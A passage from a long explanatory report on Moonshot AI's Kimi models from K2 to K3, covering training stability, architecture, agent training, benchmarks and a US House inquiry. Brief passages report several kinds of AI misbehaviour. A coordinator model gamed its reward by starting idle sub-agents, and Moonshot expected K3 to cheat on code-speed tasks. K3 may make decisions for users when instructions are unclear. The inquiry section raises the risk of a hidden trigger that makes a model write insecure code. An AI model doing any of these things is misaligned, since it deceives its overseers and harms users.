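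Moonshot's solution, QK-clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which each do their own comparisons. For each head, the training program notes the largest score S in the current batch. If S is above a limit of 100, it does the following after the optimizer's step:

1. Compute γ = 100 ÷ S.
2. Multiply the head's query weights by √γ.
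3. Multiply its key weights by √γ.

If a head's largest score is 400, γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so the program halves both sets of weights. A query of 40 and a key of 10 become 20 and 5, and their score falls from 400 to 100. The head's other scores also fall to a quarter of their value, so 200 becomes 50. If a head's largest score is 80, its weights stay as they are. Moonshot treats each head separately because only a few had the problem.

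One part of the score comes from a key that records position and that all heads in a layer share, so shrinking this key for one head would change the others too. QK-clip leaves the key unchanged and multiplies the matching query weights by the full γ, here 0.25, which reduces this part of the score by the same factor as the rest.

MuonClip is Moonshot's name for the combination of Muon and QK-clip. In K2's training, the largest attention scores soon reached the limit of 100 and stayed there until about 30 per cent of the training steps were complete, then fell to a stable range on their own. The model trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and Moonshot published the unsmoothed loss curve.

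### A design close to DeepSeek's

Moonshot's engineers say K2 relied heavily on DeepSeek's model, according to The Wire China. A comparison in K2's technical report shows that the two designs are close.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
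| Experts the router picks | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128 | 64 |

K2 is more than 50% larger than DeepSeek-V3 but uses slightly less computation per token. Moonshot added experts because it found in small-scale tests that having more of them reduced the error, even when each token used the same number. To reach a given error, a model that used one in eight of its experts needed 1.69 times as much computation as a model that used one in 48, as K2 does.

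Moonshot halved the number of attention heads from 128 to 64 to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Keeping 128 heads would have increased computation by 83 per cent on a text of 128,000 tokens, while reducing the error by only about 1 per cent. Agents build up long texts as they work, so the company accepted the small loss in accuracy.

Moonshot also tried to get more out of each good text in its training data. Repeating a text brings less and less benefit, so the company had a language model rewrite texts in different styles and from different points of view, then checked that the facts had not changed. An early version of K2 answered 23.8 per cent of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly after training on the original texts ten times, and 28.9 per cent after training once on each of ten different rewrites. For the final training, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most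 twice. This is a modest step towards Yang's third milestone, a model that writes its own training material, because the facts still came from people.

### Teaching K2 to use tools

Ordinary text contains few records of agents using tools. The K2 developer whom Kellogg quotes considered training the model on specific real programs, but some required installation and others a login. Moonshot instead created many imitation tools so that the model would learn to handle unfamiliar ones.

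The process had these stages:

1. Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, in fields from share trading to robot control.
2. It created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and set of tools.
3. It wrote tasks for each agent, with a list of criteria for success.
4. A model played the user, and another program simulated the tools. The simulator remembered earlier actions and sometimes produced errors.
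5. Another model judged each attempt against the criteria, and Moonshot trained K2 only on those that passed.

For example, an agent with a calendar tool might have to move a meeting. If the agent moves it to Friday, the simulated calendar shows it on Friday when the agent looks again. If the simulator reports that the room is taken, the agent has to find another room.

A simulated tool can behave differently from a real one, and the judge can make mistakes. For programming tasks, Moonshot therefore ran the code in real environments and checked whether it passed automated tests. It could run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

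Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning. When a task had a clear right answer, the reward depended on whether K2's answer was correct. For creative writing and other matters of taste, K2 compared its own answers in pairs and picked the better one. A model that grades itself could learn to reward its own bad habits, so Moonshot kept adjusting K2's judgement using tasks with checkable answers.

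### K2's results in July 2025

The table gives some of Moonshot's figures at the time. Newer models have long since overtaken all four.

| Test | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 65.8 | 38.8 | 54.6 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 53.7 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools) | 66.1 | 48.8 | 54.4 | 67.6 |
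| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.5 | 46.7 | 37.0 | 33.9 |

K2 was well ahead of DeepSeek-V3 at fixing software and using tools, and close to Claude at using tools. But the comparison covers only models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. Reasoning models were much stronger in mathematics, and even Moonshot's K1.5 had scored far higher on the previous year's AIME.

Users also liked K2. On 17 July 2025 it ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Wire China that the model was "not sycophantic" and would push back against users.

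OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model at about the same time, and many people blamed K2. Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* reports that someone at OpenAI called this very likely untrue. OpenAI said publicly that it needed more time for safety tests.

### From K2 Thinking to K2.7 Code

On 6 November 2025 Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2. According to the announcement, quoted in *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, 2025), it could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row and had a context window of 256,000 tokens, twice K2's.

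CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's team replied on Reddit that this was not an official number, and that the cost was hard to work out because so much of it went to research and experiments.

A rough calculation for K2's pre-training alone gives a cost similar to the reported figure. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so K2 needed 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the chip speed and rental price assumed above for Yang's 2023 budget, this takes 2.1 million chip-hours and costs about $4.2 million. The reported figure is therefore plausible for one successful run, but it can't include the experiments and salaries behind the model.

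Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, after training K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of text, images and video. In Moonshot's tests, including a small share of images from the start gave slightly better results than the common practice of adding most of them late in training. Reinforcement learning on images also improved K2.5's answers to text-only questions. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 84.7 to 86.4.

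Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026 and K2.7 Code, a version for programming, in June. K3 followed a month later.

### Agent Swarm

Most agents work through a task one step at a time. An agent asked to find the founding years of 100 companies looks them up one by one, and its context window gradually fills with search results. K2.5 introduced Agent Swarm, in which a coordinating model can divide a task among several sub-agents that work at the same time.

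Moonshot trained only the coordinator and froze the sub-agents, which were copies of earlier versions of the model. If both learned at once, it would be hard to tell which to reward, because a swarm can get the right answer even though one sub-agent made a mistake, or fail although most of them did well. The coordinator treats the frozen sub-agents' answers much like search results. Moonshot began with small sub-agents to save computation and switched to larger ones later.

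The coordinator's reward in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (sub-agents started) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + quality of the result

Without the first part of the reward, the coordinator tended to do everything itself and never learned to delegate. With only the first and last parts, it could collect rewards by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards finished work. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

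Moonshot also limited the number of steps a task could take, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each group. Suppose the coordinator uses one step to give three sub-agents 10, 12 and 8 steps of work. A single agent would need 30 steps, but the swarm's count is 1 + 12 = 13. If the coordinator divided the same work into 26, 2 and 2 steps, the count would be 27, so it learns to divide work evenly. The training tasks did not include instructions to use sub-agents, but many were too long for one agent to finish within the limit.

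In searches for many separate pieces of information, Agent Swarm cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5, and the F1 score rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. F1 combines the share of the agent's findings that are correct with the share of the correct items it found. For example, if there are 100 items to find and the agent returns 100, of which 79 are correct, it scores 79 per cent.

The factor of 4.5 is the best case, and it measures only time. Several sub-agents can finish a task sooner than one while using more computation in total. Tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as tracking down a single programming error, are harder to divide among sub-agents.

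### American companies that built on Kimi

The best-known product based on a K2 model is Composer 2, the coding agent that the American company Anysphere launched in March 2026 for its programming tool, Cursor. After users found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that the company had started from K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). He said only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

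Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". Moonshot said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

According to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, Cursor used the same base again for Composer 2.5 in May, and Cursor's own training accounted for 85 per cent of the computation. Moonshot may lose this customer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch on hardware from SpaceX, which has obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

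Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, also drew on Kimi in developing its model Inkling.

The delivery company DoorDash used K2.6 without building a new model from it. In July 2026 its co-founder Andy Fang described a code-review system that sends difficult work to an American model and simpler work to K2.6. Fang called the Kimi model "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", according to Fortune (2026). DoorDash based this claim on DashBench, its own programming test, in which the new combination beat the two Claude models it replaced. That result doesn't show that K2.6 alone was better than either Claude model.

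### Questions from the House of Representatives

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives, one on homeland security and one on China, began a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote first to Anysphere, about Composer 2, and to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The committees asked the companies which Chinese models they used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the developers, according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

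John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said the models contained "hidden vulnerabilities" and that their developers could hand customers' data to the Chinese government. The committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) also cited censorship and the allegation that Chinese companies had distilled American models.

The worry about data depends on where the model runs. If a company sends requests to Moonshot's servers in China, Moonshot receives the data. If the company or an American host runs the downloaded weights, Moonshot receives no data unless someone sends it to them. The second worry is harder to dismiss because a developer could train a model to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears, and nobody can rule this out just by looking at the weights.

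The committees drew this distinction themselves in their next letter, which they sent to DoorDash on 31 July. In it, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) accepted that running open weights on one's own systems may reduce some risks to data. They also wrote that improper distillation, even if proved, would not in itself show that a model contained malicious code. They asked DoorDash for:

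- a list of every Chinese model it had tried or used since January 2025, and where each one ran
- the methods and results of DashBench, including any sign that test questions had leaked into a model's training data
- its security tests of K2.6, including tests for behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off
- internal messages and risk assessments about choosing and keeping the model
- monthly usage and costs, and any plan for replacing the model
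- its general rules for buying and monitoring AI models
- when it first heard the allegations against Moonshot, and what it did about them

The committees wanted the documents by 14 August and an in-person briefing a week later. They did not tell DoorDash to stop using K2.6. They acknowledged that American companies choose such models because they are capable, cheap and easy to adapt, and that the United States needs better open models of its own. The two chairmen described their talks with Anysphere and Airbnb as "productive" in a statement the same day, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

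According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash replied that it looked forward to explaining how it uses AI "safely and responsibly", including American models and open-weight ones. The part of the statement Quartz quotes does not mention Moonshot.

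## How Kimi K3 is built

Kimi K3 has about 2.7 times as many parameters as K2 and a context window about eight times as long. Ordinary attention needs a lot of computing resources at such lengths, so Moonshot replaced it with a more efficient kind in about three quarters of K3's layers. The company also changed how each layer uses the results of earlier layers and how tokens reach the experts.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
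|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Share of parameters active | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 896 |
| Experts the router picks | 8 | 16 |
| Context window (tokens) | 128,000 | 1 million |

Moonshot tried the first two changes on a much smaller model. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the more efficient attention with a model of 48 billion parameters. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added new links between the layers of the same design. Yang, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin co-wrote both papers. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls K3 "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear.

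### Kimi Delta Attention

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) merges them into one table of numbers, called the state, which stays the same size however long the text gets. In K3, each attention head's state has 128 rows, one for each entry (or channel) of a key, and 128 columns, one for each entry of a value.

The simplest way to fill such a table is to multiply every entry of the key by every entry of the value and add the products to the state. A later query that matches the key retrieves the value. But if the same key arrives again with a new value, as when a program changes a variable, the query returns the sum of the old and new values.

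KDA avoids this by fading and correcting the state as each token arrives:

S ← (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α) S + β k vᵀ

- S is the state, and the arrow means that the result replaces it.
- α is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. Diag(α) multiplies each row of the state by its own number, so one channel can keep its contents for a whole document while another loses them within a few tokens.
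- k is the token's key, scaled to length 1, and v is its value.
- β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.
- I − β k kᵀ removes a share β of whatever the state currently returns for this key. (I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.)
- β k vᵀ writes the new value, also with strength β.

The head then multiplies its query q into the state, and the result qᵀS is its output.

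For example, a state could have two rows, (4, 2) and (6, 8). A token arrives with key (1, 0), value (10, 0), α = (1, 0.5) and β = 1.

1. The first row stays at (4, 2), and the second fades to (3, 4).
2. The key (1, 0) picks out the first row, so the state currently returns (4, 2) for it.
3. The new value differs from this by (6, −2). The head adds the difference to the first row, which becomes (10, 0).

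A query of (1, 0) now returns (10, 0). Plain addition would have given (14, 2), and a β of 0.5 would have moved the row only halfway, to (7, 1).

The example works cleanly because the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) do not overlap. A query of (0.6, 0.8) returns 0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.8 × (3, 4) = (8.4, 3.2), a mixture of both rows. With 128 channels, at most 128 keys can be free of overlap, so in a longer text the stored values will interfere with each other.

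The correction step comes from DeltaNet, an earlier method developed outside Moonshot. Its successor, Gated DeltaNet, added a single fading rate for the whole state. KDA instead gives each channel its own rate. *Kimi Linear* compared the methods on three artificial tasks: repeating a random sequence backwards, recalling the value that belongs to a key, and keeping track of 64 stacks of items. KDA was the most accurate as the sequences grew to 2,048 tokens. Mamba2, which fades its state but does not correct it, failed all three tasks.

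The fastest parts of an AI chip only multiply whole matrices, so they would sit idle if K3 updated the state one token at a time. K3 therefore processes 16 tokens together, which cuts a million sequential steps to 62,500. The calculation divides by the product of the fading factors, and this product can get so close to zero that the result is too large for the chip's number format.

K3 solves this by keeping every factor at or above e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. The product over 16 tokens is then at least e⁻⁸⁰, which the chip can still divide by. Kimi Linear had no such limit and needed a slower method for part of the work, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of K3's technical report and code.

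### Why 24 layers keep ordinary attention

A fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a million tokens. If a user asks for a serial number from page 3 of a long document, KDA may already have weakened it or mixed it with something else. K3 therefore keeps full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, a total of 24 of its 93 layers.

*Kimi Linear* tested several ratios on small models with the same amount of computation. The table shows perplexity on text outside the training data.

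| KDA layers for each full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Ratios of one and three gave nearly the same accuracy, and Moonshot chose three because it uses fewer computing resources. The models in this comparison had trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of which ratio is best for a million tokens. Other developers have chosen similar designs, though. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined seven recent mixed models and found that full attention typically made up about a quarter of the layers.

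The full-attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek method that K2 also used. For each token, an MLA layer stores one compressed list of 576 numbers and rebuilds the keys and values of all its heads from that list. At two bytes per number, this takes 1,152 bytes, so the cache for a million tokens would be:

- 93 × 1,152 bytes × 1 million = 107 gigabytes with MLA in every layer
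- 24 × 1,152 bytes × 1 million = 27.6 gigabytes with MLA in 24 layers

The part of the cache that grows with context length is therefore about 74 per cent smaller. The states of the 69 KDA layers add about 0.23 gigabytes to every request, whatever its length, so below about 2,900 tokens K3 needs more memory than a version with MLA in every layer. At 12,000 tokens, the average prompt length in Moonshot's published Kimi traffic, it needs about 56 per cent less.

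KDA also speeds up text generation. With a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear was up to six times as fast as the same model with MLA throughout, and Zhang and colleagues report that it also scored higher. But K3's 24 MLA layers still compare each token with all earlier ones, so their computation grows with the square of the context length. Moonshot addressed this in K3.1 Pro, which keeps the 69 KDA layers and replaces MLA with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. According to Raschka, this method uses a small component to select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to.

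K3 has no position codes, unlike Transformer-XL and most models since. It tracks the order of tokens through the fading in KDA, which leaves weaker traces of older tokens. *Kimi Linear* found that adding rotary encodings to the full-attention layers made little difference on short texts and lowered scores on long ones.

Mooncake reuses the cache when two prompts start with the same text, but the new attention made this harder. An ordinary cache has separate entries for every token, so a server can reuse it up to any point. KDA overwrites its state with each token, so the server has to save copies of the state along the way. If a new prompt matches the first 5,000 tokens of an old one but the last saved copy dates from token 4,096, K3 has to process the matching tokens after 4,096 again.

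### How well does the long memory work?

Moonshot tested the full window on BrowseComp, in which a model searches the web for hard-to-find facts. K3 scored 90.4 when it kept up to a million tokens of context, and 91.2 when its software condensed the context after 300,000 tokens. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* treats the small difference as a sign that K3 stays accurate over very long texts. K3 evidently handled the longer context, but the test doesn't show how often an answer depended on a detail from much earlier in the context.

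*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) raises the related problem of attention sinks. A sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention although it carries little information. K3's report gives test scores at a million tokens but does not measure how the model distributes its attention.

Other researchers have found a limit in KDA's update rule, which multiplies the old state by (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α) before writing anything new. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this step can never be a rotation as long as all the numbers in α are zero or positive, as they are in KDA.

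Rotations are useful for tracking things that change in cycles. Suppose a robot starts out facing north and a text lists its left turns. If each turn rotates a stored vector by 90 degrees, the vector's direction always gives the robot's heading, and after four turns it points the same way again. KDA can shrink the vector or remove part of it, but cannot rotate it this way.

Siems and colleagues removed the limit by letting α go down to −1 and β up to 2. With k = (0.71, 0.71), α = (−1, 1) and β = 2, the step rotates vectors by 90 degrees, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0). Their version did better on tests of this kind and ran at 96 to 97 per cent of KDA's speed. In ordinary language modelling, with 1.3 billion parameters, it was only about as good as KDA.

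The limit therefore seems to matter little for most text. The proof also concerns a single KDA step. K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers, so the proof doesn't mean that K3 would lose track of the robot. Siems and colleagues list several developers that have adopted KDA, including Z.ai.

### Attention Residuals

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, which the next layer takes as its input. If 90 layers have each added a result of similar size, the first layer's result makes up about a ninetieth of the total. Chen and colleagues argue that this dilutes each layer's contribution and that the total keeps growing as the network gets deeper.

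Attention Residuals replace the sum with a weighted average:

h = a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

aᵢ = exp(w · norm(vᵢ)) ÷ the sum of exp(w · norm(vⱼ)) over all earlier results j

Here h is the input to the layer, v₀ is the token's starting representation, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the results of earlier layers. Each layer learns its own list w, which works like a query. The function norm scales each result to a standard size, so that it can't get a high weight just by being large. The second line is the same softmax that attention uses, applied to layers instead of tokens.

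If the scores for v₀, v₁ and v₂ are 0, 1 and 2, their weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. In an ordinary transformer all three weights would be 1. Raschka notes in *Attention Residuals*, an explainer named after the paper, that although w is the same for every token, the weights can differ between tokens because the earlier results do. Training starts with w at zero, which gives all earlier results equal weight.

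The full version has to keep every earlier result. Attention and the experts each produce one, so the last of K3's 93 layers would have more than 180 to combine. K3 uses a block version, which adds up results in the ordinary way within a block and applies the learned weights only to the block totals. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 has seven blocks of 12 layers and one of nine. A layer can draw on at most nine sources: the starting representation, seven finished blocks and the current one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version, with only four layers per block.

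Moonshot reports that an ordinary model needs 1.25 times as much computation as one with the block version to reach the same error, which amounts to a saving of 20 per cent. *Attention Residuals*, a blog post on the paper, quotes the curves behind this figure, where L is the error and C the computation:

- ordinary model: L = 1.891 × C^(−0.057)
- block version: L = 1.870 × C^(−0.058)

The curves are very flat. With an exponent of −0.057, 25 per cent more computation lowers the error by only about 1.3 per cent, so the large saving in computation corresponds to a small gain in accuracy.

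Attention Residuals add less than 2 per cent overhead when the model runs and less than 4 per cent in training. In a comparison of two 48-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the one with Attention Residuals scored 74.6 on MMLU, against 73.5 for the other, and 44.4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 36.9. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain there amounts to about 15 more correct answers.

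### Stable LatentMoE

For each token, K3's router selects 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, or one in 56, compared with one in 48 in K2. Two further experts process every token. K3 uses a smaller share of its experts than K2 but activates a larger share of its parameters, 3.7 per cent compared with 3.1, and each token passes through more than three times as many parameters.

A layer's experts are spread over many chips, so the chips have to send tokens to each other. K2 sends each token to its experts as a list of 7,168 numbers. K3 first compresses the list to 3,584 numbers, runs the chosen experts on the short version and then expands their combined result. This compressed form is the "latent" space in the name. K3 can therefore send each token to twice as many experts as K2 without sending more numbers, since 16 × 3,584 equals 8 × 7,168. The smaller inputs also make each expert smaller,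 so the chips load fewer weights. The two experts that process every token still receive the full list.

Raschka writes that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has essentially the same compressed experts. "Stable" refers to what Moonshot added to make them work at K3's size.

Numbers can grow out of control as they pass through several matrices in a row. Inside each expert, K3 multiplies two quantities, after limiting each with the function c × tanh(x ÷ c). The value of c is 4 for one and 25 for the other, so the product can never exceed 100. With c = 4, an input of 0.5 stays almost the same, an input of 3 becomes about 2.5, and an input of 40 becomes 4. K3 also rescales the experts' combined result before expanding it.

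The router can also send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get more training, which makes the router choose them even more often, while the rest go untrained. DeepSeek's remedy adds a correction to each expert's score and raises or lowers that correction by a fixed amount after every batch. With 896 experts, the correction takes too long to work if the amount is small and overshoots if it is large.

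For K3, Moonshot instead calculates the correction directly, using a method it calls Quantile Balancing. For each token, the training program takes the highest score among the experts that weren't picked and subtracts it from every expert's score to get that expert's margin. Suppose one expert's margins for four tokens are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and its fair share is two tokens. The program sets the correction to −0.1, which leaves two margins above zero. DeepSeek's method, moving in steps of 0.01, would need ten batches to reach the same correction.

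The correction applies only to the next batch, whose tokens are different, so some imbalance remains. Moonshot's training software copies overloaded experts to less busy chips, so every chip processes the same number of tokens. Moonshot also adapted Muon to treat each attention head separately.

### Images and video

Moonshot trained K3 on text and images together throughout pre-training. A separate network of 400 million parameters, MoonViT-V2, turns an image into a series of tokens and merges each group of four into one to save space. The main model processes the merged tokens in the same sequence as the surrounding text.

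Developers usually start with an image network already trained to match pictures with captions. When Moonshot tried this, the network's gradients kept spiking during training. The company then trained the network from scratch, using only next-token prediction, and got equally good results on tests with images. Like K2.5, K3 answers only in text, so it doesn't yet fully meet Yang's second milestone.

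### Nine models distilled into one

Moonshot lengthened K3's training texts in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to a million. After pre-training and a first round of training on good examples, the company used reinforcement learning to make nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, work as an agent, and programming) and three levels of effort (low, high and max).

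The effort level determines how many tokens the model may use to reason about a problem. A solution that goes over the limit gets a reward of −1, even if it is correct. Moonshot began with the highest limit and gradually reduced it, which produced the lower-effort versions.

Moonshot then distilled the nine versions (the teachers) into one model (the student). The student writes its own answer instead of copying the teachers' text, so it learns from its own mistakes. The teacher for the relevant field and effort level computes how likely it would have been to write each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the reward is log(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.69. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

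To train K3 as an agent, Moonshot needed computers that the model could use without causing damage. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the company created more than 51 million temporary virtual machines for training and testing. A machine can spend up to 98 per cent of its time waiting for the model's next command, so Moonshot built software that pauses it in 133 milliseconds and resumes it in 49. The software can also copy a machine after the model finishes a task, so that a program can check the work without changing the original.

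Moonshot also assumed the model would try to cheat. The model earns nothing for a website that only appears to work. In exercises on speeding up code, it loses points if it stores answers from an earlier run or makes the arithmetic less precise.

At the launch, Moonshot AI described some weaknesses left by K3's training. Because K3 was trained mostly on long, difficult tasks, it may make decisions on the user's behalf when an instruction is unclear. It also depends on having all its earlier reasoning available, so its answers can become unstable when another model has handled the first part of a conversation.

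### K3's work on its own code

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as attention, on an AI chip. New methods like KDA and Attention Residuals need new kernels, and a slow kernel can cancel out what the method saves. Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work to speed up kernels.

The company did not say how it measured "most", how much engineers had to correct or how much time they saved. It published a related test in which K3 had up to 24 hours to work on four kernel tasks. K3 cut the running time of a kernel for Attention Residuals from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds and, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, that of a kernel for DeepSeek's sparse attention by 55 per cent. K3 can clearly do this kind of work, but the figure for its share of the team's output is still Moonshot's own estimate.

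### Scaling and the 2.5-fold gain

In its report on K3, Moonshot argues for more scaling, in line with Yang's confidence in scaling laws. Developers can spend computation on pre-training a larger model, or on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning afterwards. Moonshot says open-weight developers have concentrated on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and left most models at around a trillion parameters. It argues that if they all apply similar methods to models of similar size, they will get similar results while the best closed models pull ahead. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, less than half as many as K3 uses.

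Moonshot says K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's, meaning that K3's methods need about 40 per cent as much computation as K2's to reach the same error on text from outside the training data. The company measured this by fitting a curve to each model showing how that error falls as computation increases.

K3 uses about 3.2 times as much computation per token as K2 because it has more active parameters, so the figure doesn't mean that K3 took less computation to train. The figure also combines the effects of the new design with those of better data and training methods. If Attention Residuals contributed a factor of 1.25 and the gains multiply, everything else together contributed a factor of 2.

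The figure is also sensitive to small mistakes. If K3's curve is about as flat as those for Attention Residuals, a 2.5-fold gain in computation corresponds to an error in predicting text that is only about 5 per cent lower. Misjudging that error by up to 1 per cent could put the figure anywhere between about 2.1 and 3.0. A lower error also doesn't translate directly into better programming or research, which depend on later training too.

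### What Moonshot has not published

At the launch, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed the number of active parameters, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. Eleven days later, the technical report gave the number of active parameters and described many of the methods. Moonshot also published much of its engineering code, including a fast program for running KDA. The program can process text but doesn't do the calculations that adjust the weights in training, so other developers have to write that part themselves or use a slower version.

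Neither of the two detailed analyses of the Kimi K3 technical report, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, gives the number of training tokens, the number of chips used for pre-training or the cost. The first says that reinforcement learning with a million tokens of context ran on a few hundred chips per experiment.

Without the number of training tokens, outsiders cannot estimate K3's cost as closely as K2's. If K3 had been trained on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, pre-training would have taken 6 × 104.2 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 10²⁵, operations. At the chip speed and rental price used above for K2, that comes to 6.7 million chip-hours and about $13 million. The true figure is probably higher, because K3 was also trained on images, video and very long texts, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, failed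 runs and salaries.

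## The release of Kimi K3: tests, price, licence and markets

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing). The model was available immediately in the Kimi apps and through Moonshot's API, an interface developers use to send requests to a model over the internet. Moonshot promised to release the weights on 27 July. Few observers had expected a Chinese model this strong so soon. Gordon reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had thought it would take another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested early 2027.

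Moonshot's servers were nearly full within 48 hours. On Sunday 19 July the company stopped accepting new subscribers, writing that "our GPUs are feeling it" (PYMNTS, *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*). GPUs are the chips that run the model. Moonshot kept its computing power for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). It had already apologised in April, when users of K2.6 ran into usage limits and wrongly calculated quotas.

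Until the weights came out, nobody outside Moonshot could check the model's size or run it independently. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* put the active parameters at roughly 50 billion, less than half the true figure of 104 billion. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as promised, in files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 that day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, so customers no longer had to wait for Moonshot to find more chips.

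### Outside tests at launch

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published its first results for K3 on 17 July. K3 scored 57 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of reasoning, programming, knowledge and work as an agent. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. The best open-weight model until then, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51.

K3 also did well on GDPval-AA, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other:

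share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

K3 had a rating of 1,668 and Fable 5 had 1,760. At these ratings, Fable 5's work should win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons with K3's. K3 should win about 60 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8, which had a rating of 1,600.

In Arena's blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that people see). Gordon wrote that Arena had ranked K3 the best model available, but this was true only of front-end coding. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Axios also cautioned that early tests and popular demonstrations can overstate how reliable a new model is in everyday work.

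Moonshot AI published a much longer list of results with the weights. The table shows a selection, in per cent.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
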